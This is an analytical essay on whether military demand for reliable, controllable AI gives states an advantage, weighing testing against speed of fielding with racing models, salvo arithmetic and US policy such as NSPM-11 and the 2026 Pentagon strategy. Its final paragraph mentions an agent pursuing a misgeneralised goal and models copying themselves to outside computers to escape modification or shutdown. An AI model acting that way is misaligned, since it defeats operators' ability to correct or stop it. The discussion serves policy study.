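# Does the Military Need for Reliable, Controllable AI Make Safety an Advantage Between States?

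## What reliability and control mean to an armed force

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes software that recognises targets in camera and radar images, steers drones and missiles, sorts intelligence and helps staffs plan operations. The United States, China and other states are competing to put such systems into operational use. People who study AI risk disagree about how that competition affects safety. Some argue that soldiers have no use for a weapon that misfires or cannot be called back, so the state with the safer AI also has the stronger military. Others argue that a state that stops to test falls behind a rival that does not, and that war increases the pressure to skip testing.

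An army might have a drone that, once a crew has launched it, finds and attacks armoured vehicles without further human action. In trials it hits a vehicle on most flights. Sometimes it dives at a tractor, and now and then it flies on after the crew has called it off. The engineers want another year to fix these faults, and intelligence officers expect the enemy to have a similar drone in six months. Whether the army gains by waiting depends on what the extra year of work would achieve, and the answer may differ for the missed vehicles, the attacks on tractors and the failed recalls.

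### Three demands under one word

An armed force that asks for "safe" AI wants a weapon that works, strikes only what it should, and stays under its commanders' control. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers all three requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Tests must give sufficient confidence that such a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

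The directive would class hitting the tractor as an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term covers fratricide (striking one's own or allied forces by mistake) and unacceptable harm to civilians. In the directive's glossary, the Department of Defense sets the aim as an acceptable level of such engagements, rather than zero, while the force still meets its objectives. It expressly rejects the reading that the lowest risk comes from never engaging targets.

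So the demands can conflict. Nuclear forces face an acute form of this conflict, which the political scientist Peter Feaver named the "always/never" dilemma. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, explains that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without such an order. Specialists distinguish positive control, the features and procedures that let the proper authority release the weapons, from negative control, the features that inhibit their use at all other times. War on the Rocks treats a failure of either as a source of danger. A rule that two people must confirm each target creates a similar trade-off on a smaller scale, since it prevents some wrong strikes but also some right ones, because the target moves before both people have confirmed it.

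### The four terms in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which governs AI in US national security agencies, defines four properties that these systems must have. The military examples in the table do not come from the memorandum.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions | An interceptor missile launches and locks on to an incoming rocket every time, within its stated range and weather limits |
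| Robustness | The ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones | A drone that learned to recognise tanks in summer fields still recognises them under snow or netting |
| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | The crew of a patrol boat sees its unmanned escort turn toward a fishing vessel and orders it back |
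| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Developers train a planning model to look for the route with the least risk to civilians, as the commander wants, and not simply the fastest |

The last two are easy to confuse. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assesses the memorandum. Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, said that a system should be steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when it drifts. Steering happens before anything has gone wrong, and control afterwards. Control requires both a way to stop the system and a view of what it is doing, since a crew without that view cannot know when to stop it.

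Reliability and robustness meet an armed force's demand for weapons that work, and controllability meets its demand for command over them. None of the four terms refers specifically to tractors or civilians, which are covered, if at all, by the words "as required" and "given objectives". If the army's written requirement counts only vehicles destroyed, a drone that destroys both vehicles and tractors is perfectly reliable. Steerability likewise covers any objectives, good or bad. The protection these terms offer therefore depends on what the buyer writes into the requirement. A later section discusses whether they would also guard against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct or stop it.

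### Complementarity and trade-off

Economists have a precise way to state the claim that safety makes a military stronger. Let W(c, s) be the military value of a system. Here c is capability, what the system can do when all goes well, and s is safety, which for this purpose can be the share of missions, from 0 to 1, on which it behaves as its commanders want. Capability and safety are complements when the gain from extra capability,

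$$W(c+1,\, s) - W(c,\, s),$$

rises as s rises. Complementarity in this sense means that more safety raises the military value of more capability.

In the simplest case, a system's value is its capability times its safety, or W = c × s. Suppose an upgrade raises capability from 10 to 12. If s is 0.5, value rises from 5 to 6, a gain of 1. If s is 0.9, value rises from 9 to 10.8, a gain of 1.8, so the upgrade is worth nearly twice as much to the force with the more dependable system. If the formula were W = c + 10s, the upgrade would add 2 in both cases. Safety would still add value, but it would not affect how much the upgrade is worth.

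Multiplication may even understate how much reliability matters, because it counts a failed mission as zero, and some failures do damage. If a failed mission hurts the force as much as a successful one helps it, the formula becomes W = c × s − c × (1 − s), or c × (2s − 1). At s = 0.9 the upgrade now adds 1.6. At s = 0.4 it subtracts 0.4, and the force would be better off with the weaker weapon.

A trade-off exists when more safety requires giving up capability, money or time that a rival could use. It can hold together with complementarity, though people often present the two as opposites, because complementarity concerns how much safety is worth and a trade-off concerns what the force gives up to get it. In the earlier formula, W = c × s, a force with c = 12 and s = 0.5 has a value of 6. If each extra 0.1 of safety lowers capability by one unit, the force does best at s = 0.85 and c = 8.5,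 for a value of about 7.2. If each extra 0.1 lowers capability by two units, it does best at s = 0.55 and c = 11, for a value of 6.05. The force wants safe weapons equally in both cases, but it adds little safety in the second.

In Nguyen's reading, the US administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, not as a trade-off. That may well describe what the government wants, but it doesn't settle how much speed, if any, engineers must give up to add safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that safer designs can perform worse, and that developers should measure the loss in conditions close to real use. A few designs improve both safety and performance. For example, models that reason step by step in readable text perform better and are easier to oversee. The paper also treats safety as an aspect of performance, because nobody wants an unsafe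 agent.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the whole range into one parameter. In their model, rival developers divide computing power between performance and safety. The safety they get is

$$A\,X^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta},$$

where X is the computing power they spend on safety, p is performance, and A and α set how productive that spending is. When θ is above zero, better performance makes any given level of safety harder to reach. When θ is low or negative, the "safety tax", the extra cost of the safe version, is small or absent. That might happen, Jensen and colleagues suggest, when only safe systems perform well in the eyes of the market, and they give autonomous cars as the example. An army is a buyer too, and the military case for safety comes close to a claim that θ is low for weapons. The stakes are highest between close rivals. With little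 or no trade-off, developers of similar capability keep safety high in this model; with a large one, closeness leads them to cut corners.

If safety complements capability by raising the return on it, a force that gets a safer drone also has more reason to push it into harder missions. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore this kind of response among competing developers. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, calls the response risk compensation and explains that after a safety breakthrough, firms can take on riskier systems to outcompete their rivals, and the extra risk can cancel the whole benefit. Risk does fall when further performance is prohibitively expensive, because competitors then can't trade the safety gain for more performance.

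### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and teams skimp on safety because a lower s improves their chance of winning.

How far they skimp follows from a balance of gains and losses. Take the version in which nobody knows any team's capability, their own included, and capabilities fall evenly between 0 and μ. A team that shaves a sliver off its safety raises its chance of winning by that sliver divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity: 0 if the team does not care who wins, 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Against this, the team runs the extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, n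 being the number of teams. The two sides balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n},$$

with full safety whenever μ is at least e × n. For μ = 1, two complete enemies settle at s = 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. Five settle at 0.2. Halve the enmity between the two and they choose full safety. States at war, or preparing for it, presumably sit near the top of the enmity scale, so the model looks bleakest in the military case.

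The racing result depends on subtracting safety from capability. If the contest turned on their product, c × s, and safety didn't reduce capability, a team that cut safety would only lower its own score. Where safety does reduce capability, a team would still have reason to cut it, but only to the level that maximizes the product. In the earlier example that level is 0.85, and a state that went lower would have a worse weapon. When safety reduces capability more steeply, the level is 0.55, which is not very reassuring. Multiplying capability by safety therefore weakens the racing result by an amount that depends on how much capability is lost to safety.

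The same substitution changes a more recent model of rivalry between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so both states cut safety to the minimum. A state that moved from c = 12 and s = 0.5 to c = 9 and s = 0.8 would lose 3 points of security. If the model used c × s instead of raw capability, the state would gain 1.2 points, whatever the rival does.

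This repair calls for caution for two reasons. First, s in the racing model is the chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins the prize for everyone, while s in W is the share of missions that go as intended. An army could raise its share of such missions for years without changing the chance of avoiding a disaster. Second, the repair leaves out time. If the prize goes to whoever arrives first, a better weapon next year may be worth less than a poor one now.

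Fear of a common disaster can also restrain a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, observed that the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so the model leaves out what they can see of each other and how they might respond. They studied two firms that each see immediately when the other stops, and that would both lose their profits in a disaster. When the risk is high relative to the gain from continuing, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. If the firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever becomes a stable outcome again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then let the firms slow down and speed up at will. The firms raced when the risk was low and held back when it was high, but hidden capabilities made restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think both models might apply to the United States and China, though military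 secrecy seems to put the two countries closer to the case with hidden capabilities.

This restraint comes entirely from a danger that all sides share, not from soldiers wanting weapons that work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, so anyone who thinks armed forces are an exception has to explain why.

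### When military demand produces safety

The explanation would have to be that someone in the force notices that s is low, suffers for it and can raise it in time. The later sections test these three conditions against past weapons, procurement practice and recent wars.

The failure has to be visible. A missile that falls into the sea has clearly failed, but software that ranks suspected fighters may be wrong for months without anyone noticing if nobody checks afterwards who the dead were. Even when a loss is obvious, its cause can be hard to identify. The Department of Defense counts human error, coding faults, broken communications and enemy jamming (blocking or drowning out a weapon's radio signals) among the causes of failure, and a crew whose drone has vanished may be unable to tell which was responsible. A force that believes its s is 0.9 when it is 0.5 will pay for the upgrade in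 the earlier example expecting a gain of 1.8, but will get a gain of 1.

A failure also has to harm the force that fields the system, as fratricide and wasted ammunition do. Harm to civilians falls mostly on other people, and the force faces consequences only to the extent that law, politics or its own commanders impose them. A disaster that struck every country would harm the force too, but each state would consider only its own share of the damage when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

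Testers must also be able to find the failure before battle. They can simulate heat, dust, decoys and some jamming, but not what an enemy is holding back for the war. If a fault shows up only in combat, the force still has every reason to fix it, but only after suffering the consequences, when its units already have the faulty weapon.

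## The case that safer AI makes a stronger military

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, thinks armed forces have their own reasons to make AI safe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) argues that militaries want their systems to work, and that a system with large safety flaws by definition does not work well. The article is about nuclear stability, but he made the same point about weapons in general in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said commanders and operators have a strong incentive to get their weapons right because their lives may depend on them. He also expects armed forces, as fairly conservative institutions, to hold back a new weapon until it performs at least as well as the one it replaces.

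The wider argument is that a state with dependable AI gets more fighting power out of the same technology. Unreliable weapons waste sorties and munitions, and commanders won't use weapons they distrust. Weapons that escape control can hit friendly troops or widen a war, and allies will not operate beside them.

### The arithmetic of a salvo

Suppose that destroying a command post takes two working hits, and the commander wants at least a 90 percent chance of getting them. If each weapon works with probability p, independently of the others, a salvo of n weapons succeeds with probability

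$$1 - (1-p)^n - n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1},$$

where the subtracted terms are the chances of no hits and of exactly one. At p = 0.9, two weapons give 81 percent and three give 97 percent, so the commander fires three. At p = 0.3, eleven weapons give 88.7 percent and twelve give 91.5 percent, so the commander fires twelve. The better weapon is three times as reliable but cuts the salvo to a quarter, because the worse one needs a bigger margin against bad luck. Seven of the worse weapons would average slightly more than two hits, yet they would succeed only 67 percent of the time.

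Now give both weapons a heavier warhead, so that one hit is enough.

| With a stock of 120 weapons | Success rate 0.3 | Success rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Salvo size, two hits needed | 12 | 3 |
| Targets the stock can cover | 10 | 40 |
| Salvo size with the heavier warhead | 7 | 1 |
| Targets the stock can then cover | 17 | 120 |
| Gain from the warhead | 7 | 80 |

The figure of 80 overstates the reliable weapon's advantage, because a single shot only just meets the 90 percent standard. A commander who wanted 91 percent would fire two, and the gain would fall to 20, still almost three times the gain on the worse weapon. Extra range is also worth more on a reliable weapon, so range and reliability are complements. If extra range lets every salvo reach a target worth one unit more, the original stock gains 10 units at a success rate of 0.3 and 40 at 0.9.

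Failed launches can also hit the wrong target. Twelve launches, each with a 0.3 chance of success, produce 8.4 failures on average, while three launches with a 0.9 chance produce 0.3. If one failure in ten hits the wrong target, the first attack averages 0.84 wrong strikes and the second averages 0.03.

In this example, ignoring wrong strikes and the cost of launchers and crews, the reliable weapon is the better buy only if it costs less than four times as much as the other. The example also assumes that weapons fail independently, which is doubtful for drones that all run the same software, because a decoy that fools one may fool all of them. In the extreme case, where the whole salvo works or fails together, a hundred weapons that are each 30 percent reliable still succeed only 30 percent of the time. An army can make up for random breakdowns with more weapons, but not for a mistake that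 every copy shares, so reliability probably matters more for AI than the table suggests.

### Trust as a condition of use

AI strengthens a military only if its units use it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that operators adopt the AI they trust and refuse the rest, and that they will bypass a model in the field if nobody has worked out how it fails. War on the Rocks suggested in 2025 that if operators defined trustworthiness, it would be measured by adoption, and money would go to live field tests and to performance in degraded conditions.

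Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, argued with Chefitz and Haines in *Building Trust Through Testing* that rigorous testing speeds up deployment by raising trust. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Flournoy warned that unless the public believes the military uses AI responsibly, troops will probably lose confidence in it after the first serious battlefield error, and lawmakers are likely to suspend or ban it. That could delay deployment for longer than the tests would have taken.

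Flournoy wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but she does not claim that safety comes without trade-offs, and she writes of balancing it against speed. She discloses that she has advised two companies that sell AI to the military. At the launch of their report on testing, her co-author Avril Haines asked whether the Pentagon could meet high standards in a way that promotes innovation rather than stifling it, according to *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, an account from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

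Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, only partly supports this case. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he called the US–Chinese rivalry an "adoption competition". He said that a lead of six to twelve months between laboratories means little if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using what they make. He emphasised organisation and experiment, so his argument does not establish that the force with the most trustworthy AI will adopt it most widely and win. Scharre (2026) blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing procedures and military culture, although he also says that troops deserve AI they can trust. If he is right about the obstacles, better testing would remove only part of the delay. However, CNAS (2026), a report from his think tank, the Center for a New American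 Security, predicts that trust will become the main limit on adoption as AI grows more capable.

Scharre also raised the always/never dilemma in the interview, but he was discussing nuclear command and control. The dilemma applies only partly to other weapons, since a drone unit can tolerate some failures.

People can also trust a technology more or less than its reliability warrants. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which users expect too much of a new technology, then too little once it has disappointed them, and judge it correctly only with experience. He gives two examples of too little trust. Union generals in the American Civil War stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a more recent survey, soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

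In the salvo example, a commander who mistakes a 0.3 weapon for a 0.9 weapon fires three and gets the two hits only 22 percent of the time. One who makes the opposite mistake fires twelve and wastes nine. An army therefore gets the full value of a reliable weapon only when its commanders know how reliable it is. Distrust also won't keep bad weapons out of use as long as commanders expect too much of them. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough to prompt deployment but the reliability problems are still unsolved.

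Testing may not be enough to correct these beliefs. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute, Tate argues that design and testing alone cannot produce any important kind of trust. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, warns that control can become harder as AI improves. People who only monitor a display become less attentive, their skills decay, and they accept output from a generally reliable model even when it is wrong. The crew's worse performance then offsets some of the gain from the machine's greater reliability.

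### Friendly fire, escalation and allies

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, explain how a poorly validated weapon can pass its trials and still attack the wrong target. In their example, developers train a model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment fits the model more closely to the test site and makes it worse in the tropics, which it had originally learned to handle. The results they list include friendly fire and escalation. An autonomous border patrol, for instance, might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or advise soldiers to.

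That last error is worse for a government than for a patrol, because it may draw the government into a war it did not choose. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) adds that leaders may struggle to limit or end a war if fighting outpaces human decisions. States therefore have a reason to want controllable weapons even when control does not help them win battles.

The claim about allies is based more on inference than on actual cases. An ally's pilots have to fly through airspace covered by the other country's automated defences, which can shoot them down by mistake, as a US Patriot battery did to a British crew in 2003. It seems reasonable to expect allies to ask for evidence that the defences are reliable before they accept that risk. It is harder to say how many would refuse to take part, especially if they depend on the stronger partner for their defence.

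### Safety engineering in the Cold War

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use history to argue that strict safety standards are compatible with military strength. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed the first formal methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. In Starr's scheme, engineers estimate the size of a risk, and democratic institutions decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

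Engineers now use safety integrity levels to limit how often a protective function, such as a drone's recall command, may fail when needed. At level 1, the command could fail up to one time in ten, and at level 4, up to one time in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West say that engineers first conceived of safety to ensure that critical and defence systems perform. They argue that setting such limits helped the United States gain its technological and military advantage, and that loosening them for AI may put the country at a disadvantage against China.

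Khlaaf and Myers West make a persuasive engineering argument, because tests that find hazards also find faults that would stop a system from working. But they only assert their historical claim. American strength in the Cold War had many sources, and they do not measure how much of it came from risk limits or compare forces that had stricter limits with forces that had looser ones.

Their account also gives some reason to doubt that military demand produces safety. Starr observed that military organisations, like autocracies, tend to put the institution's welfare ahead of the risk to each individual. The limits that Khlaaf and Myers West admire came from elected representatives, regulators and expert bodies. If those limits did make the forces stronger, it was partly because outsiders imposed them.

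### Who buys reliability, and when

Even if every step so far holds, the argument shows only that reliability is valuable, not that states buy enough of it or buy it before a war. The commander who needs the weapon, the office that buys it and the government that pays for it have different interests.

The commander has the most to lose from a bad weapon, but will still choose one over no weapon if the enemy attacks next week. Armed forces also tolerate a lot of risk. Scharre notes that accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020. The incentives Horowitz relies on are also weaker higher in the chain of command. He told Schneider that the procedures and training that bind soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders, who may know little about AI and trust its advice too much.

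Procurement offices are accountable for budgets and schedules, which can lead them to cut testing. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rorors, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre quotes the programme manager as saying that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could. Military conservatism did not prevent this, because an organisation can be slow to adopt a technology and still rush its tests. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet went into production before its first flight.

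Flournoy considers US purchasing staff too risk-averse and wants a new group of them to be promoted for delivering commercial technology quickly. This might well speed up adoption, but it would also give those staff a personal reason to cut testing short, unless their promotions depended equally on how the systems performed afterwards.

Horowitz considers a related objection, that militaries around the world already field flawed technology, since they run information systems with well-known security holes. He replies that those systems work well until someone hacks them, whereas an algorithm may fail without enemy interference. But in saying so he concedes that armed forces tolerate flaws that do not show in daily use. Many AI faults do not show in daily use either, including some that only an opponent's deliberate attack would expose.

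Governments weigh a weapon's faults against the fear of falling behind. Horowitz can imagine political leaders pressing reluctant soldiers to adopt unproven AI quickly. Kane and Chaudhry see such pressure in NSPM-11, which requires AI to be reliable and controllable but also calls for new models to be deployed within a month. The memorandum did not assign an office to check that models meet these requirements, or direct any money to that work.

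It can also be rational for a government to skip tests in peacetime. Suppose that another year of testing costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of losses in a war. If the government puts the chance of war during the weapon's service life at one in twenty, the expected saving is $50 million, so the government does not pay for the tests. If war comes anyway, the commander who fights it would have wanted them. If the chance of war rises to one in two, the expected saving rises to $500 million, but by then the army may not have a year left for testing.

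## The case that speed of fielding matters more

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now also calls itself, adopted an AI strategy that puts speed first. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war and to track how quickly units adopt AI. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the strategy was the Pentagon's third on AI in four years, and the 2023 version also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models.

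### What "alignment" means in the strategy

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system pursues the objectives people intended for it. On that reading, Hegseth was telling the armed forces to accept AI that sometimes pursues other objectives. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) interprets the sentence this way. A University of Oxford commentary interprets it more loosely, as a decision to go ahead before safeguards are fully in place.

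Hegseth never defined "imperfect alignment", and other passages suggest a different meaning. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "aligned" and "aligns" mean only that one policy conforms to another. Three days later, he repeated the sentence almost word for word in a speech. The Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* shows that it came straight after a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". In that context, imperfect alignment could simply mean that some offices have not yet agreed.

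The technical reading seems somewhat more likely, since the memorandum mentions no committees near the sentence and "risk" would be an odd word for a disagreement between offices. The US Navy repeated the trade-off in its AI strategy of July 2026, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* also takes it to be about AI systems. On either reading, though, Hegseth accepts less evidence in advance that a system behaves as intended, because he also listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must clear away "blockers" to rapid fielding. He showed some concern for errors in the speech, where he said the department would judge models on factual accuracy and relevance to the mission.

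### Why delay can cost more than failure

A defence that arrives in the spring does not help soldiers who are under drone attack this month. In the foreword to the Navy strategy, as reported in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), Acting Secretary Hung Cao justified faster adaptation by pointing to combat at sea that year, when US naval forces defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies. If a defence that works 40 percent of the time would save 20 lives a month, delaying it for six months of further testing would mean 120 more deaths, and the improved version would have to save at least that many additional lives later to make up for the delay.

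Engineers may also learn faster from use in the field than from a test range, because they can see what the enemy does instead of having to guess. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates that outpace the enemy's adaptation. The Navy plans to measure the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response, on the theory that in a long war the side that learns fastest wins. The defence analyst Branko Ruzic makes the fullest version of this argument in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026). His main example is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it). When operators report that its range is too short, its warhead too weak or its radio link too vulnerable, the manufacturer responds within weeks.

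Militaries can also afford more failures when their weapons are cheap. A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often attacks equipment worth millions. Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost-per-effect, the total cost divided by the confirmed results. In his illustration, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one target costs $30,000. He assumes that the munition never misses, but at a success rate of 0.3 it would still cost only $100,000 per target, and it would have to fail nine times in ten to cost as much per target as the Reaper.

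The calculation treats each failure as only a $30,000 loss. That is fair when a drone crashes in a field, but not when it hits friendly troops. The Lancet is also an awkward example of tolerable failure if Russia's claim of a 77.7 percent hit rate is true, because the weapon would then be fairly reliable as well as cheap. Ruzic acknowledges that technical reliability suffers under the Russian approach and that secrecy limits public checks on failure rates.

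A system that passes every test may be out of date when it arrives. Ruzic estimates that Western programmes take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment, while adversaries adapt in six to eighteen months. Software goes out of date even faster, yet Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the US government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but concede that security reviewers examine one fixed version of a model, which is often obsolete before they finish the paperwork.

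Finally, a rival may not wait for a state to finish its safety checks. Ruzic cites articles by Wang Ronghui in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, on "dissipative warfare", which aims to create disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy can restore order. Ruzic reads Wang as wanting to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review, certification and audits. Ruzic admits that he infers China's approach from published doctrine and exercises, because its institutions are opaque to outsiders. His evidence is therefore better on what Chinese writers want than on how fast China fields reliable AI.

 

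In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one side argued that AI might give a great power such a decisive advantage that adopting an imperfect strategy now is better than waiting for a perfect one. The other side replied that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves. Annett and Giordano (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that pressure to keep up with rivals can make institutions less willing to evaluate systems thoroughly.

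### How long a war has to last before waiting pays

Suppose a force at the start of a war can field a system now at reliability 0.4, or wait six months and field it at 0.8. If the benefit is reliability multiplied by months in service, waiting is better only if the war lasts more than 12 months, and it yields nothing if the war ends within six. In a nine-month war, fielding now yields the equivalent of 3.6 months of perfect service, and waiting yields 2.4. In a 24-month war, fielding now yields 9.6 and waiting yields 14.4.

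More generally, if a delay of d months raises reliability from r₁ to r₂, waiting pays in wars longer than

$$L^{*} = \frac{r_2\, d}{r_2 - r_1}.$$

Nobody knows L, the length of a war, in advance. The US carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days during its 2026 campaign against Iran, and a system six months from completion when the campaign began would have been finished too late for any of them. By contrast, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had lasted 24 months by February 2024 and was still going on.

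The formula also shows that waiting for perfect reliability is rarely worthwhile. Davidson argues in *Risk and Reward in the AI Arms Race* that speed matters more in war than perfect reliability. If raising reliability from 0.8 to a perfect 1.0 took another year of testing, the delay would be worthwhile only in wars longer than 66 months. The harder choice is whether to field a poor system now or wait for a decent one.

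Enemy adaptation and the risk of early defeat both strengthen the case for speed. If the enemy changes its jamming during the six months of tests, and the finished system achieves only 0.5 in battle while the one already in use stays at 0.4, the break-even point moves from 12 months to 30. In a 24-month war, waiting loses its advantage if going without the system for six months adds more than a one-in-three chance of losing the war in that time.

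Learning through use can remove the break-even point. Suppose the system fielded at 0.4 improves steadily as troops use it and reaches 0.8 after a year, half as fast as it would on the test range. Fielding it now is then better in a war of any length. A force could get much the same result by fielding the poor version and replacing it with the tested one after six months, if it had enough engineers to field one while testing the other.

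The untested system might also shoot down an airliner and bring another country into the war, a loss equal to 60 months of perfect service. If the chance of this is 5 percent over the war, and six months of testing would eliminate it, fielding the system now carries an expected loss of 3 months of perfect service.

| Months of perfect service gained | L = 9 | L = 12 | L = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait six months for 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
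| Field now, reliability stays at 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Field now, reliability rises to 0.8 over a year | 4.95 | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| Field now with the same learning and a 5 percent chance of the accident | 1.95 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

Including the accident makes waiting the better choice again, but only narrowly. In wars of a year or more, fielding now and waiting come out equal if the chance of an accident is 4 percent, so the decision depends on whether the true figure is 3 or 5 percent. A force can hardly know that about a system it has not tested. Testing might also miss the fault, and if it only halved the risk, fielding now would again be the better choice.

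### Objections and replies

In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, object that the Pentagon judges success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth ordered metrics for "mission impact" as well as usage, and future funding is to depend mainly on both. But he did not define mission impact, and usage is much easier to count. The Pentagon's generative AI platform grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder, but those figures do not measure whether its answers were right. The Navy's measure has a similar flaw, since a quick response to new data scores well even if it is the wrong response.

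Abou-Elias and Hartung note that during the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons needed only one bomb per target. Government auditors later found that the air campaign used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. Ruzic's cost-per-effect would show such a gap between claimed and actual performance, because it counts only confirmed results. So at least one supporter of speed has a reasonable answer to the objection, although his measure requires battlefield data that a force at peace doesn't have.

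The lack of such data is also the main weakness of fielding systems quickly in peacetime. The Lancet improves because its makers learn from failed attacks on a real enemy. Without that feedback, the system in the example may stay at 0.4. If the war is more than six months away, waiting does no harm, because the better system will be ready when the fighting starts. Ruzic accepts that Ukraine's methods depend on a threat to the country's existence and that other states cannot reproduce those conditions without a comparable war. He proposes permanent arrangements to test US systems in allies' wars, with ethics boards that decide within 72 hours.

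Hegseth replies that the United States is "done running a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries run a wartime arms race. He plans quarterly exercises in which forces fight each other with AI-coordinated swarms, which would supply some of the missing feedback. It is too early to say how much, and the start was not encouraging. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. War does not guarantee feedback either. They found that nobody could say how many objects the Pentagon's Maven targeting system had identified correctly during the Iran campaign.

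A force can also shorten the tests instead of skipping them. The Department of the Air Force (2026) committed to validation methods "built for the speed of AI". If testing took three months instead of six, the break-even point would fall from 12 months to six. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the security review, which assesses whether a model endangers the network it runs on, but keep a separate, independent check of whether the model does what its vendor claims. This work needs skilled staff. A legal commentary, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, warns that the Pentagon has made it easier to waive requirements while losing the procurement staff who would judge which waivers are safe.

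The argument from learning also assumes that operators will notice faults and that engineers can then correct them. CNAS describes a software agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level of a game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. A targeting system with a similar fault could perform well for months, and making it more capable might only make it better at finding the wrong targets. CNAS also warns that models could copy themselves to outside computers, and their operators would then lose most of their ways to change them or shut them down.

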